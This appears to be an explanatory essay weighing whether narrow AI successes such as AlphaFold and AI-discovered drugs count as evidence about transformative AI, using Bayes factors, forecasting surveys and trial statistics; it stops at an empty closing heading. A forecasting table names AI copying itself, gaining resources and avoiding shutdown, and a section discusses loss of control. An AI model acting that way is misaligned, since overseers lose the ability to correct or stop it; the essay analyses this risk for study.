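# What the successes of narrow AI show about how transformative AI will turn out

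## The claim and the terms it uses

Many of the clearest scientific successes of artificial intelligence (AI) come from tools that do one job. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment often took a year or more, according to the retrospective *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025). AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes very accurately at an international competition in 2020, and two years later DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other tools propose drug molecules, find tumours on breast scans or predict whether a new compound will be toxic.

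Many people make some version of the argument that AI has already done good in particular fields, so more powerful AI will do more good. Whether this follows depends on what "more powerful" means and what kind of good they have in mind.

### Who draws the inference

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argues from the protein work. In a November 2025 retrospective, he and his colleagues called AlphaFold "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science". Three months later he forecast a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new materials for energy, again citing AlphaFold as the proof of concept (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*).

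In the slides of his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) gave his reason for expecting one success to lead to others. He described a single method behind DeepMind's systems, which learn a model of some environment from data or simulation, then use it to guide a search through an enormous number of possibilities towards a stated objective. The search may be for the best move in Go or the best drug molecule. If he is right, AlphaFold is one instance of a general method, and the open question is how many of the problems people care about have the same form.

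Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reasons from the general trend in AI instead. Altman's most quoted statement is from a blog post of 23 September 2025, *Abundant Intelligence*. If AI stays on its expected trajectory, Altman wrote, "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Compute is computing power, and ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman added that the same amount of power could provide a tutor for every student on earth, and argued for building enough data centres that nobody would have to choose between the two. Altman cited no medical result. By August 2026 AI data centres worldwide already ran on an estimated 30 gigawatts, as the news site Transformer pointed out, and cancer was still killing more than 188,000 people a week. This is weak evidence against Altman's claim, since those data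 centres serve every use of AI and Altman had written "maybe".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spoken of AI fitting as much as a century of biological progress into five to ten years. On 15 August 2026 he wrote on X that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and called this by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own (quoted in Willison 2026). He argued that most people would find an advertisement about curing cancer deceptive, and that only an actual cure would win them over. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma 2026) reports that he also mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine. Amodei is one of the people best placed to list AI's large benefits, and he treats most of them as still to come.

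People also use the inference in politics, to argue that if an AI far more capable than people would cure cancer, anyone who slows its development is letting patients die. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, described this argument on the center's podcast in 2026 in order to dispute it. Emilia Javorsky, his guest and a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that today's medical results come from specialised models that scientists train on carefully curated data for one problem. She said that people who promise a cancer cure lump these results together as evidence for a quite different kind of system.

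### Narrow, general-purpose and transformative AI

Four terms describe the kinds of system at issue. The most useful definitions of two of them are in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The report defines *narrow AI* as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. It defines *general-purpose AI* as AI that can perform a variety of tasks across different contexts. This includes today's large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, translate or program, and the agents that companies build on them.

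*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Altman has called it "a weakly defined term", and writers disagree about how capable such a system must be. Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the cognitive tests that psychologists use on people.

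*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever form it takes. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016 and found that most newcomers misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound modest. Others have since used the term more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions, one of which requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", while another covers anything from a single narrow task to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI by its effects, whereas AGI is defined by its abilities, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains.

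Transformative AI, as defined, need not be a single system that can do everything. A large collection of specialised tools, each as good in its field as AlphaFold is in structural biology, would qualify if together they remade medicine, energy and industry. Transformative AI might also arrive as general agents that do most of the work people now do at a desk. Existing narrow tools are much the same kind of thing as the specialised tools in the first case but rather different from the general agents in the second, so their successes are better evidence about the first. People who cite AlphaFold as a sign of what is coming seldom say which of these futures they mean.

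The line between narrow and general is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. AlphaFold 2 came close to the narrow end, since it took in an amino acid sequence and predicted the protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures and interactions of proteins, DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose AI because users can adapt such models to further tasks, such as finding the sites where a drug molecule could bind. Their glossary also has an entry for specialised models trained on biological or chemical data, which fits AlphaFold 3 equally well.

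Drug-design systems are a little broader. DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs new proteins that attach to chosen target molecules, including some associated with cancer and diabetes. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, has built what it calls a unified drug design engine. Its president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that he hoped one day to name a disease, click a button and receive the design of a drug for it. Such a system would carry out many scientific tasks in response to one request, but all of them would serve the single purpose of designing drugs.

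Agents such as ChatGPT Work, which carries out complex, multi-step jobs, are at the broad end. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) presents this as a move from "asking" to "doing". Bengio and colleagues define an *AI agent* as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the Web.

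Systems along this scale differ in the range of tasks they can do and in how much they do before a person looks at the result, and either can change without the other. AlphaFold 3 has a wider range than AlphaFold 2, but both give a predicted structure to a researcher, who decides what to do with it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes another distinction, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, between depth (how well a system does a task) and breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). AlphaFold has great depth and little breadth. "More powerful AI" can therefore mean a system that does a task better, does more kinds of task, or acts with less supervision, and success on one of these measures may be weak evidence about the others.

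### Three questions inside "how it will turn out"

The word "good" in the inference similarly covers several questions. Someone who asks how transformative AI will turn out may want to know how large the benefits will be, such as how many diseases it helps to cure and how much richer or better educated people become. They may also be asking about human control, meaning whether people will still be able to direct these systems and stop them. Or they may be asking whether anyone will use AI to do serious harm, and whether the gains will reach most of humanity or stay with a few companies and governments.

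Control has two parts, alignment and people's ability to stop a system. An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers and users intend. People have little reason to stop an aligned system, and a badly aligned one may do limited damage as long as they can notice the problem and switch it off. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. They also describe a passive version, in which a society relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that human control weakens even though no system has resisted anyone.

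Company leaders separate these matters when they write at length. In *The Gentle Singularity*, another post from 2025, Altman expects faster science to improve the quality of life enormously. He then lists two further tasks: solving the alignment problem, and making very capable AI cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He doesn't treat either as a result of faster science.

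AlphaFold's predictions are good reason to expect more from AI in biology, because they show that a learned model can solve a problem that scientists had worked on for decades. They provide almost no information about whether people could control an agent that runs a laboratory or a company. AlphaFold takes a protein sequence and returns a predicted structure, so its task involves no opportunity for disobedience. We should expect its predictions to be equally accurate whether or not later agents prove easy to control.

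AlphaFold offers some evidence about how the gains from AI will be shared, though most of it concerns the choices of its owner. DeepMind and its partner EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, put the predicted protein structures in a free database, which more than 3 million researchers have used, over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. This is an encouraging precedent, but DeepMind could have kept the predictions to itself, and Isomorphic uses its own engine to develop medicines commercially. Skill in biology can also be misused. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new general-purpose models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

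A large benefit also does not settle how fast to go. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Transformer quotes, carries a genetic mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She does not deny that AI may help find a cure, but she writes that she would wait a little longer for it if that let people approach the technology more carefully.

### What a clinical trial tests

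Medicine, the field that company leaders cite most often, has an established way to measure benefit. Developers first test a possible drug in cells and animals, the preclinical stage. Phase 1 tests whether the drug is safe enough to continue, and at what dose, in a small group of people, often a few dozen healthy volunteers (in cancer, usually patients). Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and for side effects, in up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators rely heavily on the result when they decide whether to approve the drug. A drug can therefore pass Phase 1 before anyone has shown that it helps patients.

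A drug is called *AI-discovered* if AI gave researchers substantial help in finding its target in the body or in finding or designing its molecule. People disagree about how much help is substantial. When a cancer vaccine from the drug company Moderna made news in August 2026, many people in the technology industry presented it as an AI discovery. *Transformer* called this a huge stretch because nearly all large biomedical projects use machine learning, as this one had, and trials had begun before ChatGPT existed. No drug labeled AI-discovered had reached the market by August 2026.

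### Three readings of the record

People draw three different conclusions from these successes. Hassabis and others take them as encouraging evidence about the more powerful AI to come. Javorsky draws nearly the opposite lesson for policy, that specialised tools already deliver the medical progress, so society can have the benefits without a race to build superintelligence. A third group thinks the successes show little either way about how transformative AI will turn out, because the two kinds of system differ too much. These views can overlap, since someone may think AlphaFold is good evidence that transformative AI will bring large benefits but almost no evidence about whether people can control it.

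## When a success counts as evidence

AlphaFold is evidence that transformative AI will turn out well only if AlphaFold was more probable in a world where transformative AI turns out well than in one where it turns out badly. If it was equally probable in both, it is not evidence for either outcome, however impressive it is.

Suppose a friend recommends a restaurant because it was full on Saturday night. If every restaurant in the street fills up on Saturdays, the crowd is no reason to think this one is good. A crowd on a wet Tuesday would be a better reason, because bad restaurants are usually empty then.

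### The Bayes factor

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest when written with odds, which compare the probability of a hypothesis with the probability of its rival. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the rival is true)

The fraction in brackets is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A Bayes factor of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 counts against the hypothesis. Even if a theory predicted an event with near certainty, the event barely supports it over a rival that predicted the event almost as firmly.

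### A worked example

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance of going well and a 50% chance of going badly. Narrow AI has by now produced several major scientific successes. If the probability of this was 0.95 given that transformative AI will go well, and 0.90 given that it will go badly, the Bayes factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The person's probability that it will go well then rises from 50% to 51.4%.

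The second figure is high because the bad outcomes that people worry about mostly involve AI that works. A system that escapes human control, or helps someone build a weapon, has to be very capable, and it is hard to see how researchers would build one with methods that had failed on every earlier scientific problem. Both hypotheses also assume that transformative AI arrives, and AlphaFold is better evidence about whether it will arrive than about how it will turn out.

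If we accept a 0.90 probability of narrow successes in a world where AI goes badly, those successes can only slightly raise the probability that AI goes well. Even if they were certain in a world where AI goes well, the Bayes factor would be 1 ÷ 0.90, which would raise that probability from 50% to only 52.6%.

Now suppose the successes had never come. The probability of that was 0.05 if AI is going to go well and 0.10 if it is going to go badly, so the Bayes factor is one half, and the forecaster's probability that AI will go well falls from 50% to 33%. Failure would have been much stronger evidence than success because it would have been much more surprising. Before looking, the forecaster should have given success a probability of 92.5% (halfway between 0.95 and 0.90) and failure 7.5%. Weighting the two possible updated probabilities by those chances, 0.925 × 51.4% plus 0.075 × 33.3%, gives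 back exactly 50%.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models pick out informative questions, states the general rule that a person's belief before learning an answer equals the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Otherwise people could expect, on average, to become more confident by looking, and so they should already be more confident.

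Anyone who counts a success as good news about transformative AI must count a failure as bad news. Someone who would have dismissed a failed AlphaFold as irrelevant because proteins are a special case cannot cite the working AlphaFold as evidence for optimism. Likewise, a pessimist who finds the successes alarming, as a sign of how powerful AI is becoming, has to grant that a decade of failures would have been reassuring.

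### Benefits and control need separate figures

The estimate changes a good deal when the hypothesis is only that the benefits will be large. If AI's benefits will be modest, learned models are more likely to stall on hard scientific problems, so a success like AlphaFold's is less likely. Suppose the probability of such a success is 0.8 if the benefits will be large and 0.4 if they will not. The Bayes factor is then 2, and a prior of 50% rises to 67%. Without such a success, it would have fallen to 25%.

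The Bayes factor for human control is 1 because, as argued in the previous section, AlphaFold would be just as accurate whether or not people keep control.

| Hypothesis, starting at 50% | Chance of narrow successes if true | Chance if false | Bayes factor | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI goes well overall | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51.4% | 33% |
| The benefits are large | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% | 25% |
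| People keep control | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

All of these figures are open to dispute. An optimist could argue that narrow successes make transformative AI more likely to come as a collection of specialised tools, which people can control more easily than general agents, and so put the last Bayes factor a little above 1. A pessimist could answer that successes attract money and encourage haste, and put it a little below 1. But to move the factor far from 1, either would have to explain why AlphaFold would probably have failed in the world they are arguing against, which is much harder.

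Nobody can look these probabilities up, because there are no past AI transitions in which to count how often narrow tools succeeded first. Dai and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. They can see how far the price moved after the actual outcome, but not how far it would have moved after the opposite one. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a result that looked doubtful beforehand soon seems inevitable. The probability to use is the one a person would have given before knowing the result.

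### Twenty successes are not twenty pieces of evidence

There are many narrow successes, and a supporter of the inference might reply that small pieces of evidence add up. Twenty successes with a Bayes factor of 1.06 each would have a combined factor of about 2.9, which would raise a probability of 50% to 75%. With a factor of 2 each, the figure for large benefits, twenty successes would turn even odds into odds of more than a million to one.

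Both calculations are wrong for the same reason. We can multiply Bayes factors this way only if each observation is independent of the others once we know which hypothesis is true. The successes of narrow AI are far from independent, because they come from similar learning methods, the same growth in computing power and, in several cases, the same laboratory. For example, after AlphaFold 2, nobody on either side should have been very surprised by AlphaFold 3.

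The correct figure for a second success is its probability given the first. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that after AlphaFold each further success had a probability of 0.99 if AI is going to go well and 0.985 if it is going to go badly. Each further success then has a Bayes factor of about 1.005. All twenty successes together raise the 50% to about 54%, whereas the naive sum gave 75%.

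A new success adds more evidence when it shares fewer causes with the earlier ones. A result in a field with little data to learn from would count for more than another protein model. So would the first approval of an AI-discovered drug, because approval depends on how patients respond to the drug.

### Selection

The argument so far assumes that people observe the success itself. Most people only hear about one from someone else, which can be much weaker evidence.

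Suppose there are fifty AI projects in medicine (the numbers are again made up). Each has a 30% chance of success in a world where AI suits medicine well, and a 10% chance in a world where it does not. If we pick one project in advance and it succeeds, the Bayes factor is 3. The same success is much weaker evidence if we hear only about successes, because we would almost certainly hear of at least one in either world. The probability that at least one of the fifty succeeds is almost exactly 100% in the first world and 99.5% in the second. The Bayes factor is then 1.005, so a person who was 50% confident that AI suits medicine well should now be 50.1% confident.

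The remedy is to count the attempts. Fifteen successes in fifty attempts is what we would expect in the first world, and it would be extremely unlikely in the second. We cannot make this comparison if we know only about the fifteen successes.

Successes can be over-reported even when no one is dishonest. Drug companies sometimes leave failures unpublished, but journalists also prefer discoveries to dead ends, and people rarely write five-year retrospectives of tools that did not work. Collections of alarming AI behaviour are skewed in the same way when they leave out uneventful cases.

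AlphaFold's accuracy at the 2020 protein structure competition is not a product of selective reporting, because the organisers chose the proteins and scored every entrant. But Hassabis and others chose protein structure as their example of what AI can do for science after AlphaFold had succeeded. To estimate how often AI transforms a scientific field, we need a list of fields chosen without regard to whether AI transformed them.

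### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

The Bayes factors above are guesses. One way to improve on them is to ask informed people, before an event, how it would change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, published two studies of this kind in 2024. Both collected their forecasts in 2023 or earlier, so they record what people thought around the release of GPT-4.

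For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, arguing online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

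Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would shift their forecasts most. The researchers picked the most promising of about 250 ideas and asked each participant how likely the event was, and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. They didn't ask how likely catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen, but calculated it from the averaging rule described above. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, thinks a crux event is 35% likely, and would raise their forecast to 28% if it occurred must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

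The median forecasts for some of these events show how differently the two groups would read the same news.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk forecast: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
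| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a median over a group, so the entries in a row may come from different people and need not average back to a single starting point.)

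Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a person can expect to learn from an answer, given how likely each answer is. They expressed it as a percentage of what the person would gain from an infallible oracle. With the illustrative figures from earlier, learning whether narrow AI succeeds provides about 0.7% of what an oracle would on whether transformative AI goes well, and about 12% on whether the benefits are large.

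Unlike the Bayes factor, the measure accounts for how unlikely an event is. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. That is a Bayes factor of more than 10, but they thought such events so unlikely that the question had very little value to them.

The best single question for reducing the disagreement was the one about self-copying, resources and shutdown, which named the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals). For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, forecasts differed by 22.7 percentage points. The researchers expected the answer to reduce that gap to about 21.5 points, or by about 5%. Most of the expected narrowing came from the case in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned participants become slightly less worried. These participants, at least,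 did not hold the kind of theory that critics of AI risk arguments object to, one that fits any observation.

Arithmetic is part of the reason no question did better. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of the later beliefs would then exceed 0.1%. The sceptics therefore had to expect that most news would barely change their estimates. The groups also trusted different people. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether forecasters or researchers like its own members would change their minds, and the sceptics would not have changed their estimates at all if prominent alignment researchers had changed theirs.

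After eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. By then each side could state the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

### A scientific success among the questions

The mathematics question was the closest on the list to AlphaFold. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or the Collatz conjecture. The typical sceptic would not have changed their forecast. The concerned group's medians imply a Bayes factor of roughly 1.2 in favour of avoiding catastrophe.

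That small shift may be noise, since participants spent at most ten minutes on this forecast and wrote little about their reasons. The researchers also calculated that the answer would move the median pair slightly further apart.

In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, was proved with AI. If a panel judged that AI supplied the key steps, the question has resolved as yes, years early, although both groups thought this unlikely. Based on the groups' 2023 forecasts, this success, one of the greatest AI could have in science, should leave the concerned participants a few points less worried than they would otherwise be, and the sceptics about as worried as before.

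Economic gains were no better as a crux. More than half of each group thought that faster US growth by 2030 would not affect the risk of catastrophe. One participant explained that large gains from AI could be a good sign, because companies would have found the systems aligned enough to be useful, or a bad one, because the systems would be more capable.

The researchers also asked about a much bigger boom, in which world output rises 15% or more above its previous peak in a single year before 2070. This question was more informative for the concerned group than any about 2030. Their median forecast of catastrophe was 26% if such growth occurs and under 20% if it doesn't. So for this group, evidence that AI will make the world much richer was also evidence of greater danger.

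The forecasts are fragile in several ways, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. When concerned participants had ten minutes to say what their estimate would be after two escalating disasters caused by AI, the median answer was 37%. When they had about an hour for nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below where the group had started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, because some people thought that such disasters would frighten governments into acting in time. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the study said the growing political response to AI was the reason, although concerned participants had often said that specific new policies would change their estimates little.

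### Which questions are worth asking

The second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a way of finding better questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023 the researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person which events would shift their estimate of the probability that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviews yielded 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their own forecasts.

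McCaslin and colleagues took the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions compared with them were more informative than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference despite the small number of forecasters (p = .025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the advantage was elevenfold but not statistically significant.

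The top question, whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response, had 6.3% of the value of an oracle. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems in some country will take away many people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. The third, at 1.7%, was about revenue from deep learning. None of the top five was about a cure, and the one on biology was about whether pathogens capable of causing extinction will become feasible.

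The popular questions did far worse. The best, on whether OpenAI's "superalignment" effort to align very capable AI would succeed, scored 0.28%, and a well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. The researchers point out that people on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right. Nearly half of the platform questions were about how fast AI would advance, while experts in the interviews put relatively more weight on alignment and concrete harms.

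These studies show that news of discoveries does little to shift forecasts of catastrophe. Neither measured how the same news affects forecasts of the benefits, where the worked example suggests a much larger effect.

Finding informative questions is also hard for AI. Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at FRI, had eight models propose events within a 30-day window that might bear on 293 questions on the betting site Polymarket, then measured how far the price moved when each event was settled. The best three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, only narrowly beat a baseline that chose moments at random. A proposed question scored zero if nobody could tell whether its event had happened. Dropping such questions instead could have rewarded models for being vague. A forecast that "AI will go well" is also too vague to check until someone specifies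 which outcomes would count as going well.

### What the expert panel has said since

FRI's main source of forecasts is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. Some of its questions are about scientific and medical successes. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to the panel's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

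The spread around that median is more useful here. On his blog, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance of a solution by 2040 at 81% and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%. These forecasts give a Bayes factor of 2.7, since a solution by 2040 is 2.7 times as probable on the first group's view of AI progress as on the second's. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should therefore have moved to about 73% for the faster one when the Riemann hypothesis was solved.

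The experts were just as far apart on medicine. The top quarter expected 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 to come from AI-discovered drugs, while the bottom quarter expected 10%. A run of approvals for AI-discovered drugs in the next few years would therefore be good evidence about which group understands the benefits better.

In these surveys the panel forecast the successes themselves, while in its surveys of risks and benefits it compares scenarios for the overall pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June, describes a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow scenario, and a 10% chance in the rapid one, that by 2100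 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

The next survey asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the panel expects more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that cannot currently be eradicated and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. The experts therefore associate rapid progress with both much larger benefits and five times the risk of catastrophe.

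This matters for narrow successes because the pace of progress is one of the main things they are evidence of. Suppose someone thinks the slow and rapid scenarios are equally likely and, for simplicity, ignores anything in between. On the experts' figures, that person should put the risk of catastrophe at 6%. If a proof or a new drug raises their probability for the rapid scenario to 70%, their estimate of the risk should rise to 7.6%, and their estimate of the medical benefits should rise too. Hassabis's reading of AlphaFold includes only the rise in expected benefits.

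The panel has also raised its forecast of AI's importance by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average forecast of experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They used Nate Silver's ten-point scale of how much a technology changes the world, for good or ill, which puts electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. In a separate question, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

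All of these conditional figures depend on people answering an awkward question. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecast of risk "if the government regulates AI" mixes the effect of the regulation with what people could infer from its passage, since governments might act only after a scare. The inference is what matters when judging narrow successes as evidence, because AlphaFold's success can be a sign of how transformative AI will turn out even if it has no effect on the outcome.

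AI forecasters struggle with conditional questions too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post by Scott Alexander, they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasts, but they did significantly worse when FRI tested them on conditional ones about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that top superforecasters were still ahead. FRI has still begun to use AI for conditional forecasts. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe every week, including how it would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

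## How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Researchers have tried to count the failures of AI-discovered drugs along with the successes. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the first count in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. They found that AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 much more often than other drugs, and passed Phase 2 about as often. News coverage focused on the Phase 1 result, as in Health Tech World's headline *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024).

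### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, which build their research around AI, and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that they defined AI-discovered drugs broadly, counting small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had helped to discover, older drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs aimed at a target that AI had found. About half of the studies were in cancer.

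By the end of 2023, 24 of these 75 AI-discovered drugs had finished Phase 1, and 21 of them (87.5%) had succeeded. Ten had Phase 2 results, and four of those had succeeded. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 67 of the 75 were still in trials in 2023.

With so few drugs, both observed rates could be far from the true rates by chance. A 95% interval is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the observed count. For 21 successes out of 24, that range is 69% to 96%. For 4 out of 10, it is 17% to 69%, so the true Phase 2 rate could be well below that of ordinary drugs or more than double it.

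### What counts as the industry average

There is no agreed figure for how often ordinary drugs succeed, and the choice of figure matters a lot. Jayatunga and colleagues compared their results with historical rates of 40–65% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. The financial data company PitchBook uses 52% and 29%, from an industry study of trials between 2011 and 2020 (full set in Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025), *2026 Healthcare Outlook*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells the public that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1 and about 33% from Phase 2 (figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*).

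The Phase 1 result looks good against any of these rates. If AI-discovered drugs had a 52% chance of passing, 21 or more out of 24 would pass about once in 3,500 tries. If they had a 70% chance, that would happen about 4% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the advantage over the FDA's figure is much smaller than the one reported in headlines.

In Phase 2, by contrast, AI-discovered drugs had a success rate of four out of ten. That equals the historical average used by Jayatunga and colleagues and is eleven percentage points above PitchBook's current industry rate of 29%. Wright and colleagues make both comparisons in PitchBook's outlook. They describe the 40% as in line with historical averages in their text, while their table compares it with the current industry rate and calls the difference a 38% improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm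 Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* follows the table and says the AI figure still beats the industry average.

Even if 29% is the right comparison, ten drugs with no advantage would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. Four successes in ten are only 1.3 times as probable if AI-discovered drugs pass Phase 2 at a rate of 40% as they are if the rate is 29%. With that Bayes factor, someone who began at 50% on the higher rate should move to 57%. Researchers would need results from about 140 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is almost twice as many drugs as Jayatunga and colleagues found in all phases together.

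### Later counts

The most careful newer figures come from IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled drug programmes at small biotech companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few programmes had gone through Phase 3 to analyse.

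IQVIA's researchers included only programmes in which they could verify that the company had used AI, so the group is small. Roland says that success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year. So far, only small companies have had the advantage.

A more favourable 2026 figure comes from PYMNTS, a business news site, which reports that 45% of drugs at AI-native biotechs advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, but says the clinical data behind this are limited. The 45% rate is above both of the averages people use for Phase 2. But the IQVIA comparison, which shows no Phase 2 advantage, has the better control group, because small biotechs differ from large drug companies in many ways besides their use of AI.

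Reviews in scientific journals mostly agree with IQVIA. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". According to that paper, AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but those candidates have as much difficulty in Phase 2 as any others.

### What the rates would mean for 100 drugs

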